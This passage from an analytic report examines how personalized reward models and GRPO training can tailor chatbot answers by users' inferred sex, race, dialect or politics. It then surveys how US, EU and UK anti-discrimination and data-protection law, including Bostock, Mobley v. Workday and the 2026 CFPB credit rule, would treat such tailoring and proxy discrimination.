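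Group membership can enter the model through those patterns. Because the model has only J numbers for each user, it has to combine tastes that often occur in the same people. In the invented population above, one base reward might favor both warm answers and low salary figures. Each time Robin chose a warm answer, the weight on that base reward would rise, and the score of the high salary figure would fall.

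The system estimates a new user's weights from 10 to 20 comparisons, with a penalty that shrinks the weights towards zero. When the weights are zero, all answers score the same and every prediction is 50%, so a user with no history doesn't start from a group's average. The system also chooses which pairs of answers the user compares, picking those for which its prediction is most uncertain. These comparisons should fill the most important gaps in the data, provided that they cover the subject the user later asks about.

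Other designs learn an embedding, or list of numbers, for each user. Poddar and colleagues describe one by Li and colleagues that maps user information to this embedding and feeds it to the reward model. If the user information includes a demographic profile, the user's group is an explicit input. If it includes only an account number and a history of choices, the embedding can still come to reflect the group in the same way as in the worked example. A related design, the Pluralistic Alignment Framework, treats each user as a mixture of a few typical users, any of whom may well be typical of one sex or age group.

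### Personas written by a language model

SynthesizeMe, a method by Ryan and colleagues, builds a persona (a description of the user in ordinary words) in three steps. First, a language model reads a prompt and two answers, explains which answer the user might prefer, and predicts the user's choice. It has no background information about the user, and the researchers call its explanations pure speculation at this stage. The program discards explanations that led to a wrong prediction and keeps the set that works best on held-out comparisons. Second, the language model turns these explanations into a persona. Third, the program adds the user's most informative past choices to the persona. A reward model or judge then reads the result along with each new question.

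The check on held-back comparisons removes only guesses that fail to predict the user's choices, so a guess about the user's group stays if it happens to predict them. Language models also rely on their own stereotypes when they guess. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' experiments, the models inferred that a user who mentioned miso soup was Asian.

Unlike a vector, a persona can be read, so a reviewer would notice "a woman in her fifties" but might see nothing wrong with "values modest, reassuring advice", which could have the same effect on Robin's salary figure. Ryan and colleagues sorted the personas from one dataset into 13 clusters. The cluster labels described tastes, such as analytical depth, creativity or humor, and none named a demographic group. The personas were also imprecise. An AI judge found that 56% of those written by the largest model matched what the user had said they wanted,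 but 46% to 47% matched a randomly chosen user too.

P-GenRM, a method by Zhang and colleagues, generates a new persona for each question. It uses three of the user's past choices to describe the user and write a scoring scheme, for example 30 points for helpfulness and 20 for factual accuracy. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, its accuracy was 72.7% with three past choices and 59.8% with one.

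The method then borrows openly from other users. It sorts people into 50 clusters according to their written preferences, finds the most similar users, and scores each answer as they would:

final score = average of the user's own scores + average of similar users' scores

Both averages count equally, so similar users' scoring schemes can override those of the person who asked. Suppose Robin's own schemes give the high figure 7 points and the lower one 6, while similar users' schemes give them 5 and 8. The lower figure then wins by 14 points to 12.

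Borrowing from similar users improves accuracy. With 16 scoring schemes for the user, P-GenRM was right 73.9% of the time on the Chatbot Arena data, and adding eight similar users raised this to 75.9%. Using similar users alone gave only 66.9%. Zhang and colleagues recommend the technique especially for new users, for whom the model has the least data and the cluster's average matters most. The clusters are based on preferences, not demographic data, so whether they match demographic groups depends on whether preferences differ by group.

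### Ordinary reward models react to identity too

A reward model with no user representation can still respond to group cues in the prompt, and it can fit some groups' views better than others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared the scores of seven open reward models with Americans' answers to 493 survey questions. Overall agreement varied from model to model, but ranking the 60 demographic groups by their agreement with each model gave similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models' scores best matched the answers of people from the South and people with less formal education. Instructing the models to take a particular group's point of view did not remove the pattern.

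*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how the score of a fixed answer changes when the prompt mentions a different group. The team, mostly at Meta, built pairs of prompts that differed only in a word for race or sex, such as "I'm a white person" and "I'm a Black person". They used the 1,737 pairs for which a good answer should be the same, sampled 16 answers to each prompt, and kept the answers that contained no demographic words. They then scored each answer under both prompts with Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model.

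| Answers written to | Score under the white or male prompt minus score under the Black or female prompt |
|---|---|
| White prompts | +0.331 |
| Black prompts | +0.153 |
| Male prompts | +0.379 |
| Female prompts | +0.088 |

The same text scored higher when the person in the prompt was white in 69% of the race comparisons, and when the person was male in 74% of the gender comparisons.

Demir and colleagues split these figures into two parts. The first is a constant bonus for white or male prompts, calculated as the average of the two figures for each attribute. It is about 0.24 for race and about the same for gender. The second is a bonus for answers scored under the prompt they were written for, calculated as half the difference between the two figures. It is about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender.

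The constant part is larger, but it cancels out when answers are compared because it adds the same amount to all of one user's scores. The smaller part changes rankings. When an answer written to a white prompt is compared with one written to a Black prompt, the first answer's lead is on average 0.178 points (0.331 − 0.153) larger for a white user than for a Black user. If the two answers were otherwise equally good, the predicted preference for the first would be about 52% for a white user and 48% for a Black user.

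That effect is small and comes from one reward model, with the group stated outright. Most users reveal their group less directly, for instance through dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts with pairs of answers, in mainstream American English and in a version that a rule-based program had translated into African American English. On average, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often in the translated version. For example, one model scored a refusal above an answer containing a PIN in mainstream English, but reversed that order when the question was translated as "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

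Mire and colleagues also kept the prompt in African American English and varied only the dialect of the reply. All 17 models scored the reply in mainstream English higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. Because these scores compare replies to the same prompt, they would steer a chatbot towards answering in mainstream English. Some speakers may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect less desirable than one that used standard English.

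Part of the result may come from the translation program. On 2,365 pairs of texts where people wrote both versions, some reward models scored the mainstream English version higher and others scored the African American English version higher. Those texts were mostly tweets, which reward models don't normally score.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found that the direction also depends on the task. Ten reward models scored the same correct answer to a problem written in each dialect. These are the average differences, with positive numbers where the score was higher for mainstream English:

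| Task | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

The mathematics figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and all the effects are small. For every model, the effect changed direction between tasks. Further training could also reverse the direction, as it did for one Llama model, which went from +0.41 to −0.19. An average over all tasks would hide most of this variation.

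Yang's figures show that the scores respond to dialect. But they compare one answer across two prompts, so some or all of the difference could be a constant that cancels out when answers to the same prompt are ranked. Mire and colleagues' test of replies is better evidence that rankings respond to dialect too.

### From the reward to the answers

Many developers train policies with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a batch of answers, 16 in Demir and colleagues' experiments. The reward model scores them, and the training program standardizes each score within the batch:

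advantage = (score − batch average) / batch standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The program never compares one user's batch with another's, so it cannot detect that two users with the same question are receiving different advice.

In the salary example, the high figure's margin was +0.3 for Alex and −0.2 for Robin. If each batch contains eight drafts with the high figure and eight with the lower one, otherwise identical, the high figure gets an advantage of +1 in Alex's batch and −1 in Robin's, and the lower figure gets the opposite. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the margin, so a margin of 0.02 would produce the same advantages as a margin of 2. Real drafts also differ in quality, which increases the standard deviation and weakens the figure's effect on the advantage, so the effect is strongest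 when the drafts are otherwise about equally good.

The average reward rises for both users during training, so a developer who watches it will see the policy getting better at pleasing everyone.

Demir and colleagues observed such a divergence in training. They started with a small language model they had trained only on conversations that mentioned no people. To compare its answers for two groups fairly, they swapped the demographic words in one set and scored both sets under the same prompt. At the start, the two sets scored nearly the same. After 1,000 steps of ordinary GRPO, answers written for a group scored clearly higher under that group's prompt than answers written for the other group. The model had become more helpful overall, but it had also learned to tailor its answers by race and sex. Its yes-or-no decisions about people differed more between groups than those of any other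 model in the comparison.

Even a model trained with one of the study's countermeasures could tailor its answers crudely. When asked about the role of a female change management executive, it listed gender expertise and inclusion among the duties, but for a male executive it listed human resources and risk management.

The reward model in that experiment had no user representation. A personalized reward model adds one, which creates a second source of tailoring that developers train the policy to follow. Poddar and colleagues give the policy the same vector z as the reward model and train the policy to earn a high reward across many values of z. If z carries the user's sex, this training teaches the policy to behave differently for women and men.

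Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with GRPO on P-GenRM's scores, and three AI judges rated how well its answers suited each user's past preferences. Training raised the average rating from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5, while a model almost nine times as large averaged 3.16. Evidently, personalized rewards can change what a policy writes. The judges rated each answer against its own user's history, so a policy that always gave Robin the lower figure could still score well if Robin's past choices suggested a preference for modest advice.

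## What the law counts as disparate treatment

Even if Robin could prove that a reward model chose the lower salary figure because it took Robin for a woman, Robin might have no legal claim. No single US statute forbids businesses to treat people differently by sex or race. Instead, federal statutes cover particular activities, and each has its own list of protected attributes:

| Activity | Main federal law | Protected attributes |
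|---|---|---|
| Work | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | race, color, religion, sex, national origin |
| Work | Age Discrimination in Employment Act; Americans with Disabilities Act | age from 40; disability |
| Housing | Fair Housing Act | race, color, religion, sex, national origin, disability, having children |
| Credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) | race, color, religion, sex, national origin, marital status, age, income from public assistance, use of consumer credit rights |
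| Contracts | Section 1981 (Civil Rights Act of 1866) | race |
| Hotels, restaurants and other public accommodations | Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | race, color, religion, national origin |

A disparate treatment claim needs a covered activity, a protected attribute, worse treatment, and proof that the attribute caused it. US courts also require the difference in treatment to be intentional.

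In a 2024 order in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over hiring software, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out what a rejected job applicant must allege to claim disparate treatment. The applicant must allege that they belong to a protected group, were qualified, and suffered an adverse employment action. They must also allege either that similar people outside the group fared better or that other circumstances suggest discrimination.

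### Causation

Title VII forbids employers to discriminate against someone "because of" sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this covers firing a worker for being gay or transgender. The Court applied a but-for test, in which judges "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". If an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but keeps a woman who is attracted to men, changing the employee's sex changes the outcome.

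Sex doesn't have to be the only or main cause. The Court imagined an employer who fires any woman he discovers to be a Yankees fan but tolerates male fans. Each woman is fired partly for being a fan and partly for being a woman, and the second cause is enough to make the firing illegal. The employer also can't defend himself by showing that he treats women as well as men overall, because the statute protects individuals. A model that favors women on one question and men on the next could therefore violate the law on both questions.

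A true generalization about a group is no defense either. The Court cited its earlier decision in *Manhart*, which held that a Los Angeles employer violated Title VII by requiring women to pay more into a pension fund because women tend to live longer. A reward model that assigns Robin the average preference of women relies on a similar generalization.

In the salary example, suppose that an employer uses the reward model to choose starting salaries, and that the scores for Alex and Robin differ only because of inferred sex. If best-of-two selection chooses between one draft of each kind, changing the inferred sex always changes Robin's figure, so inferred sex is a but-for cause.

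A trained policy makes this harder to prove because its answers vary at random. With η = 1, the policy gives the lower figure to 55 of every 100 users like Robin. If it took them for men, 43 would get it. Assuming nobody would get the lower figure only if taken for a man, 12 of the 55 received it because of inferred sex, but nobody can tell which 12. Each of the 55 has a little over a one-in-five chance of being among them, which falls short of the more-likely-than-not standard that a plaintiff in a civil case normally has to meet. With η = 10, the numbers are 88 and 5, so inferred sex accounts for more than nine in ten of the lower figures.

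Title VII also has an easier standard. Since 1991, a plaintiff can win by showing that sex was a "motivating factor", sometimes even if the outcome would have been the same without it. The Supreme Court has refused to extend that standard to age claims or Section 1981 claims.

If a model's only input is text, changing Robin's sex without changing any words in the chats would not change the score. An auditor could instead change the cues in the text or the model's internal inference about Robin's sex, but whether a court would accept that as changing Robin's sex depends on how the court treats proxies.

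### Intent

Discrimination can be intentional without being hostile. *Bostock* compares it to deliberately burning down a neighbor's house, which is arson even if the aim is a better view. Likewise, a developer who conditions a reward model on users' sex does so deliberately, even if the aim is to make answers more helpful.

Knowing that a system has unequal effects is not enough to establish disparate treatment. Derek Mobley, the plaintiff in the hiring case, argued that Workday knew its software had discriminatory effects. Judge Lin's order in *Mobley* dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because binding precedent requires more than awareness of harmful consequences, but it left open the possibility of reviving them if evidence of intent emerged.

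Putting each user's sex in the prompt so that a reward model's scores can depend on it is good evidence of the developer's intent. But when an encoder learns to represent sex from users' past choices, as in variational preference learning, the developer may never have decided that scores should depend on sex.

The hardest case is a company that keeps using the model after an audit finds that the encoder represents sex and that salary scores depend on it. The company could argue that it merely knows about an unequal effect. A plaintiff could answer that the company has knowingly adopted a rule based on sex, which is different from knowing that a neutral rule burdens women. *Bostock* gives the plaintiff some support, since the Court said that an employer who deliberately sets a sex-based rule is liable regardless of what he knows about individual applicants. But the employers in that case had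 chosen their rule, whereas the model may rely on sex without anyone having chosen that rule.

### How much harm is enough

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Muldrow v. St. Louis*, a police sergeant alleged that her department had transferred her to a less desirable job because she was a woman. Her rank and pay stayed the same. The city argued that Title VII covers only significant disadvantages, since the statute lists refusing to hire and firing before other discrimination. The Court answered that the listed acts are alike in being employment actions, regardless of how much harm they cause.

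According to Justia's summary of *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), an employee has to show some harm to a term or condition of employment, but the harm doesn't have to be significant. If an employer's tool lowered someone's actual pay because of sex, even by the $400 or so that Kearney and colleagues measured, that would probably be enough. But the harm has to concern employment, and a chatbot's suggestion that Robin ask for less doesn't itself set Robin's pay.

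### When the system guesses wrong

Suppose the employer's tool wrongly infers that a man named Robin is a woman and offers him less. Title VII refers to discrimination because of "such individual's" sex. Read literally, those words exclude him, because his actual sex did not lower the offer. For this reason, some lower courts have rejected claims based on an employer's mistaken belief. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has taken the opposite view in its guidance on race, which covers people an employer wrongly believes belong to a racial group.

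Other federal law is clearer. The Americans with Disabilities Act expressly protects people whom an employer regards as disabled. In *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), a First Amendment case, a city demoted a police officer because his superiors wrongly thought he was campaigning for a mayoral candidate, when he was only picking up a yard sign for his mother. The Supreme Court allowed his claim because the city's reason for demoting him mattered, even though it was based on a mistake.

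The same approach would suit inferred attributes because it depends on how the system classified the person. No ruling extends it to all of Title VII, so a misclassified user's claim is uncertain.

European law more reliably protects people who are treated worse because of a protected attribute they do not have themselves. In *Chief Constable of Norfolk v Coffey* (2019), the English Court of Appeal upheld the claim of a police officer who had some hearing loss but was not disabled. A senior officer had refused her a transfer because the officer believed her hearing loss would become a disability. In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that a shopkeeper who was not Roma could complain about an electricity company's treatment of a mainly Roma district, because it harmed her as well as her neighbors.

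### Direct discrimination in the EU and UK

Unlike disparate treatment, direct discrimination doesn't require intent to discriminate. The claimant must have been treated worse than someone in a comparable situation, but that person can be hypothetical, so the claimant doesn't need to find a real one.

In the leading British case, *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the council let people of pensionable age swim free at its pool. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so although Mr. James and his wife were both 61, only he had to pay. The council had meant to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that its motive was irrelevant because Mr. James would have swum free if he had been a woman.

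In Europe, a defendant can sometimes justify indirect discrimination by showing that a neutral practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. That defense is generally available for direct discrimination only when the attribute is age. Other exceptions are narrow, such as a job that genuinely requires someone of a particular sex. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge women and men different premiums based on statistics. Even accurate data showing that women prefer lower figures would be a poor defense for giving women lower figures.

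These rules suit machine learning better than the American ones, because a claimant doesn't have to prove what the developer intended. Robin would still have to link the lower figure to sex. EU law also treats some criteria "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute as the attribute itself.

### Which chatbot answers these laws cover

Most conversation with a chatbot falls outside the federal statutes in the table. If an assistant writes blander stories for users it classifies as women, or gives them worse cooking advice, it isn't making a decision about a job, a home or a loan. Title II doesn't cover sex discrimination, and it applies to places such as hotels, restaurants and theaters. A federal court in Virginia held in *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003) that an online chat room was not such a place.

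Robin's career assistant is probably outside Title VII as well, because it advises the applicant, while the employer decides the pay. That could change if the assistant also looked for vacancies. Title VII covers employment agencies, including anyone who regularly helps workers find opportunities with employers, even for free. In *Mobley*, the court held that Workday was not an employment agency, partly because nobody alleged that it brought job listings to people's attention. A career assistant that chose which vacancies to show Robin would be much closer to meeting the definition.

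Other assistants work for the party making the decision. An employer might use one to rank applicants or propose starting pay, and a landlord might use one to screen tenants. In lending, the law covers much more than the decision to approve or refuse a loan. *12 CFR Part 1002*, a guide to the credit discrimination rules from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), lists applications, standards of creditworthiness, servicing and collection among the activities covered. The law would therefore cover a bank's assistant that quoted a higher interest rate because it inferred that the applicant was a woman.

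Some laws are broad enough to reach general chatbots. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act requires all businesses to offer full and equal services regardless of sex, race and other traits, and the state's courts have applied it to online businesses. A claim under the Act usually requires intentional discrimination. Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers services to the public, paid or free, and forbids providers from giving someone worse service because of a protected attribute. A British user who got worse answers because of their inferred sex could have a claim even if the conversation had nothing to do with work. EU law also covers services, but only for race and sex, though member states may go further.

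### Who could be liable

One company may train the language model, another may adapt the reward model and build a hiring tool, and an employer may then use the tool. The employer is the obvious defendant under Title VII, but *Mobley* shows how a developer can be liable too.

Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. His applications didn't state his race or age, but they showed that he had graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. The court accepted that the software could plausibly have inferred both traits from those facts.

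Workday argued that these laws don't apply to software vendors. The court disagreed because the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. A vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, even if software performs that function. But a spreadsheet program doesn't become an agent when an employer uses it to filter out everyone over 40, because the program isn't involved in the hiring decision.

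The court tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers don't know it does this. The employers wouldn't be liable for intentional discrimination because they had no discriminatory intent. If the law didn't cover the vendor, nobody would be liable.

The EEOC had supported Mobley, arguing that Workday was both an agent and an employment agency, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. The court accepted only the agent argument and let Mobley's disparate impact claims continue on that basis.

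The case grew in June 2026, when Judge Lin ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to Workday even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because the company allegedly acted from its California headquarters (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She also allowed a claim that the software rejects people based on "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in their employment history. Workday denies the allegations and says its technology considers only qualifications.

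These rulings determine which claims the plaintiffs may try to prove, not whether the software discriminated. They also leave the supplier of a general-purpose model in a different position from Workday, since employers may never have delegated any decision to that supplier. A company that trains a reward model specifically to rank applicants is easier to describe as the employer's agent.

Vendors face similar claims over housing. In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled in 2023 that tenants could pursue disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act against SafeRent, whose scores landlords used to screen applicants. SafeRent later settled.

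### Political opinion

Törnberg and Schimmel found that models change their answers considerably when users state their politics, but none of the federal statutes in the table protects political opinion. An American employer or lender can generally treat Democrats and Republicans differently without violating these statutes. The First Amendment places further limits on government bodies.

Some local laws prohibit political discrimination, which Title VII does not. The District of Columbia protects political affiliation, defined as belonging to or endorsing a political party. Seattle protects political ideology, which covers beliefs about government as well as party membership. Both laws apply to employment, housing and public accommodations. An employer that lowered pay offers to people whose chats suggested conservative views might therefore violate Seattle's law but not Title VII.

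European protection against discrimination based on political opinion is limited. The EU's employment directive covers "religion or belief", which the Court of Justice distinguishes from political opinion. In Britain, a protected philosophical belief can have political content, but supporting a party alone isn't enough to qualify. Northern Ireland has its own legislation against discrimination based on political opinion.

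EU data protection law does more. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of personal data that reveal political opinions, ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Sex and age are not on the list. Three rulings by the Court of Justice show how far the prohibition extends to inferences:

- In *OT* (2022), a Lithuanian ethics law required the online publication of declarations that named officials' partners. The Court held that the names were sensitive data because readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from them.
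- In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), which concerned data on people's visits to websites and apps, the Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.
- In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court treated customers' online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though a customer might be buying for someone else.

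Under these rulings, if a user representation such as a vector or persona reveals a user's politics, a company can't escape the prohibition by arguing that it never asked about them or that the inference might be wrong. But the rulings set no threshold for how strong a statistical trace must be before data "reveal" an opinion. Almost any long chat history contains some trace of its author's politics, so a very broad reading of "reveal" would make ordinary text sensitive data.

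In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an additional exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite efforts to avoid collecting them. A developer who found such data would have to remove them. If that took disproportionate effort, the developer would have to prevent the system from using them to produce outputs. A developer whose reward model scored answers by inferred politics would have difficulty meeting that condition.

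The GDPR restricts the use of data, so a company can violate it without treating anyone worse. It could do so by inferring Robin's politics without consent, even if the answers Robin gets never changed.

### The US retreat from disparate impact

Until recently, an American plaintiff who couldn't prove intent could often claim disparate impact instead. If she showed that a practice burdened one group more than others, the defendant had to justify it. The federal government began to withdraw its support for these claims in April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible".

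An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court has recognized it under the Fair Housing Act. Private plaintiffs can still sue under both laws, as Mobley is doing. But agencies can stop bringing such cases and can change their own regulations.

The most important change so far is in credit law. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the "effects test", the agency's name for disparate impact, which had been in the regulation that implements ECOA since 1977. The final rule was issued in April and took effect on July 21, 2026.

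The CFPB bases its argument on ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws whose text refers to the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act's phrase "otherwise make unavailable". ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" listed traits and contains no such phrase. Opponents reply that the Supreme Court used the same words in *Griggs*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact in employment law, and that congressional reports from the 1970s show that lawmakers had *Griggs* in mind. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims.

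The rule keeps the ban on disparate treatment, which covers some uses of proxies. Under comment 6(a)-2 of the official interpretation, the Act now prohibits neutral practices only where neutral criteria "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and someone "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on those characteristics.

The word "applied" extends the prohibition beyond the person who built the model. A bank could violate it by adopting another company's user vectors to charge women more. But the comment requires a purpose, so a bank that merely discovered a link between the vectors and sex could argue that it had no such purpose. Because the prohibition also covers "advantaging", a developer who uses a proxy to raise women's scores might violate it, even if the aim is to correct the model.

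For example, a lender's assistant might quote women higher interest rates than equally creditworthy men, although nobody designed it to. Under the old regulation, a borrower could base a claim on that difference, and the lender then needed a legitimate business reason that it couldn't satisfy as well by less unequal means. Under the new one, the borrower has to show that the system used sex, or an intentional proxy for it. The case therefore depends on what the model represents, how that affects its scores and what the lender intended.

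Many commenters on the proposal warned that intent is especially hard to prove for AI-driven credit models. The CFPB answered that proxies and pretexts for discrimination remain unlawful, and that disparate impact liability could burden AI developers and make it harder to expand access to credit. It declined to say whether lenders may estimate applicants' demographics to check their own compliance.

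The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. Encouraging one group no longer counts as discouraging anyone else. If a bank's assistant urged Alex to apply for a loan and gave Robin a neutral answer, the difference alone would not count as discouragement.

Borrowers still have some alternatives. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a National Consumer Law Center analysis, points to the Fair Housing Act for mortgages and state laws for other credit. It also notes that a court could reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA, since judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute.

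Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued first, in Washington, D.C., asking the court to set the rule aside, but didn't request a temporary halt. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*), while the first was still unresolved (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

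Colorado has moved in a similar direction. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, the state replaced it with SB 26-189. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists the provisions that were removed, including the duty of care, the risk management programs and the impact assessments.

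Colorado's new law applies from January 1, 2027 to automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and insurance. Companies must tell people when they use such a system and explain unfavorable outcomes within 30 days, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*. People can ask for human review and for the correction of inaccurate personal data, but the law doesn't require companies to correct opinions, predictions or scores. For example, a job applicant could correct a wrong graduation date but might have no right to correct a reward model's score.

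The law excludes language systems that only provide information, and this exclusion probably covers Robin's career assistant. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem.

The replacement followed a lawsuit against the original act by Elon Musk's company xAI. The US Justice Department moved to join the suit. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the suit might continue against the new law and could delay it.

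Colorado's older anti-discrimination laws still apply to these decisions. When someone sues under those laws over a decision that an automated system influenced, SB 26-189 divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to fault. A developer is generally not liable if the deployer used the system in a way the developer neither intended nor documented. A company can't use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination onto its business partner.

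## When an input is a proxy for a protected attribute

Several of the legal disputes above, including those over the CFPB's credit rule and Workday's hiring software, depend on the meaning of "proxy". A proxy is an input that stands in for a protected attribute, but lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about when an input does this.

Developers can't avoid the question by deleting the attribute. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue that a learning algorithm will find substitutes for a trait if the trait helps to predict an outcome and no permitted input captures that information more directly. Removing the most obvious substitutes only makes the algorithm rely on less obvious ones. Almost everything people write is at least slightly related to their sex or background, so a developer who removed every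 substitute would have little left to personalize with.

### Four test cases

Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, a draft paper by a legal scholar, compares rival definitions using examples such as these:

- The law forbids a life insurer to use genetic information. The insurer's algorithm charges more to members of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease.
- A bank's algorithm has no data on applicants' race but uses their postcodes to predict who will repay a loan. It turns down Black and Latino applicants more often than others.
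- A hiring algorithm marks down graduates of Wellesley and Smith, two American women's colleges.
- Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men.

The support-group example simplifies US law. The federal ban on genetic discrimination covers health insurers and employers but not life insurers, and state laws vary. The veterans' preference example comes from a real case, *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1979.

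### Inputs that predict only through the attribute

The simplest definition counts any input correlated with a protected attribute as a proxy. Tschantz (2022) shows why this is too broad in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele is correlated with race because the allele is more common in some racial groups. But a doctor who uses the test to predict sickle-cell anemia isn't using it as a stand-in for race, since the allele itself causes the disease. Correlations also depend on who is in the data. An input might be correlated with race in Atlanta but not in Georgia as a whole, and it is unclear which population the definition should use.

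Prince and Schwarcz add the condition that the input must harm a protected group and be useful to the decision-maker at least partly because of its link to that group. To test why the input is useful, a statistician can add the protected attribute to the model and check whether the input still helps to predict the outcome. If the insurer's model included each applicant's genetic risk, membership of the support group would probably add nothing to its predictions, so membership is a proxy for genetic risk.

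In their version of the example, the group campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which are linked to certain cancers. Charging members more would probably harm African Americans disproportionately. But membership would be a proxy for genetic risk rather than race, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that included race.

Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, gives an invented example. A bank predicts loan defaults from two inputs, a change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts, and each explains half of the variation in defaults. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, it explains all of the variation and the other two inputs contribute nothing, which shows that both were proxies for marital status.

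It is less clear whether a postcode is a proxy for race. Postcodes are also related to wealth and income, so they would still help to predict repayment in a model that included race. Hellman concludes that the postcode isn't a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's account, which she takes to require that all of an input's predictive power come from the attribute. Their wording, "at least in part", is looser, so the postcode could still be a proxy if adding race weakened its predictive power without eliminating it.

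### Links that come from past injustice

In earlier work, Hellman proposed and then criticized a definition that suits the postcode better. Under that definition, an input is a proxy if it is correlated with a protected attribute and past discrimination or injustice explains the correlation. Discrimination in housing and lending helped segregate American neighborhoods, so postcodes qualify.

*The Hard Proxy Problem* (Johnson, 2024) defends the related view that discrimination against a group must explain why the algorithm selects the people it does. As Hellman describes the theory, the input doesn't need to be correlated with the group today. Johnson rejects definitions based on correlation alone and those based on the decision-maker's intentions.

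The support group is a problem for both versions. People with a genetic disease would probably seek each other out even if society had never discriminated against them, so past injustice doesn't explain the link between membership and the disease.

### Inputs chosen for their effect on a group

Under US constitutional law, the decision-maker's purpose is decisive. Massachusetts legislators could easily have foreseen that a preference for veterans would keep women out of civil service jobs, because the military then excluded women from most positions. In *Feeney*, the Supreme Court nevertheless held that the preference was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted it "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it.

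Hellman points out that learning algorithms would hardly ever use a proxy under this definition, since developers rarely tell them to find substitutes for race or sex. In the 2026 essay *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, Swisher considers the doctrine essentially useless for algorithms because they have no intentions, although their developers may have them.

It is also unsettled whether purpose alone can make the use of a neutral criterion unlawful. Suppose a university favors applicants whose parents didn't go to college because it hopes to admit more Black and Latino students. In a July 2025 memorandum to federal agencies, which Hellman quotes, US Attorney General Pam Bondi condemned the intentional use of neutral criteria, such as "lived experience" or geographic targeting, as proxies, whether to help or harm a group. The CFPB later used almost the same words in comment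 6(a)-2 of its credit rule. The memorandum is guidance from the executive branch, and legal scholars still disagree about whether such policies are lawful.

The three accounts give different answers in the four cases:

| Case | Statistical account | Historical account | Intentional account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic-disease support group | proxy | not a proxy | not a proxy |
| Postcode in lending | depends on the wording | proxy | not a proxy |
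| Women's college | probably a proxy | probably a proxy | not a proxy |
| Veterans' preference | not a proxy | probably a proxy | not a proxy |

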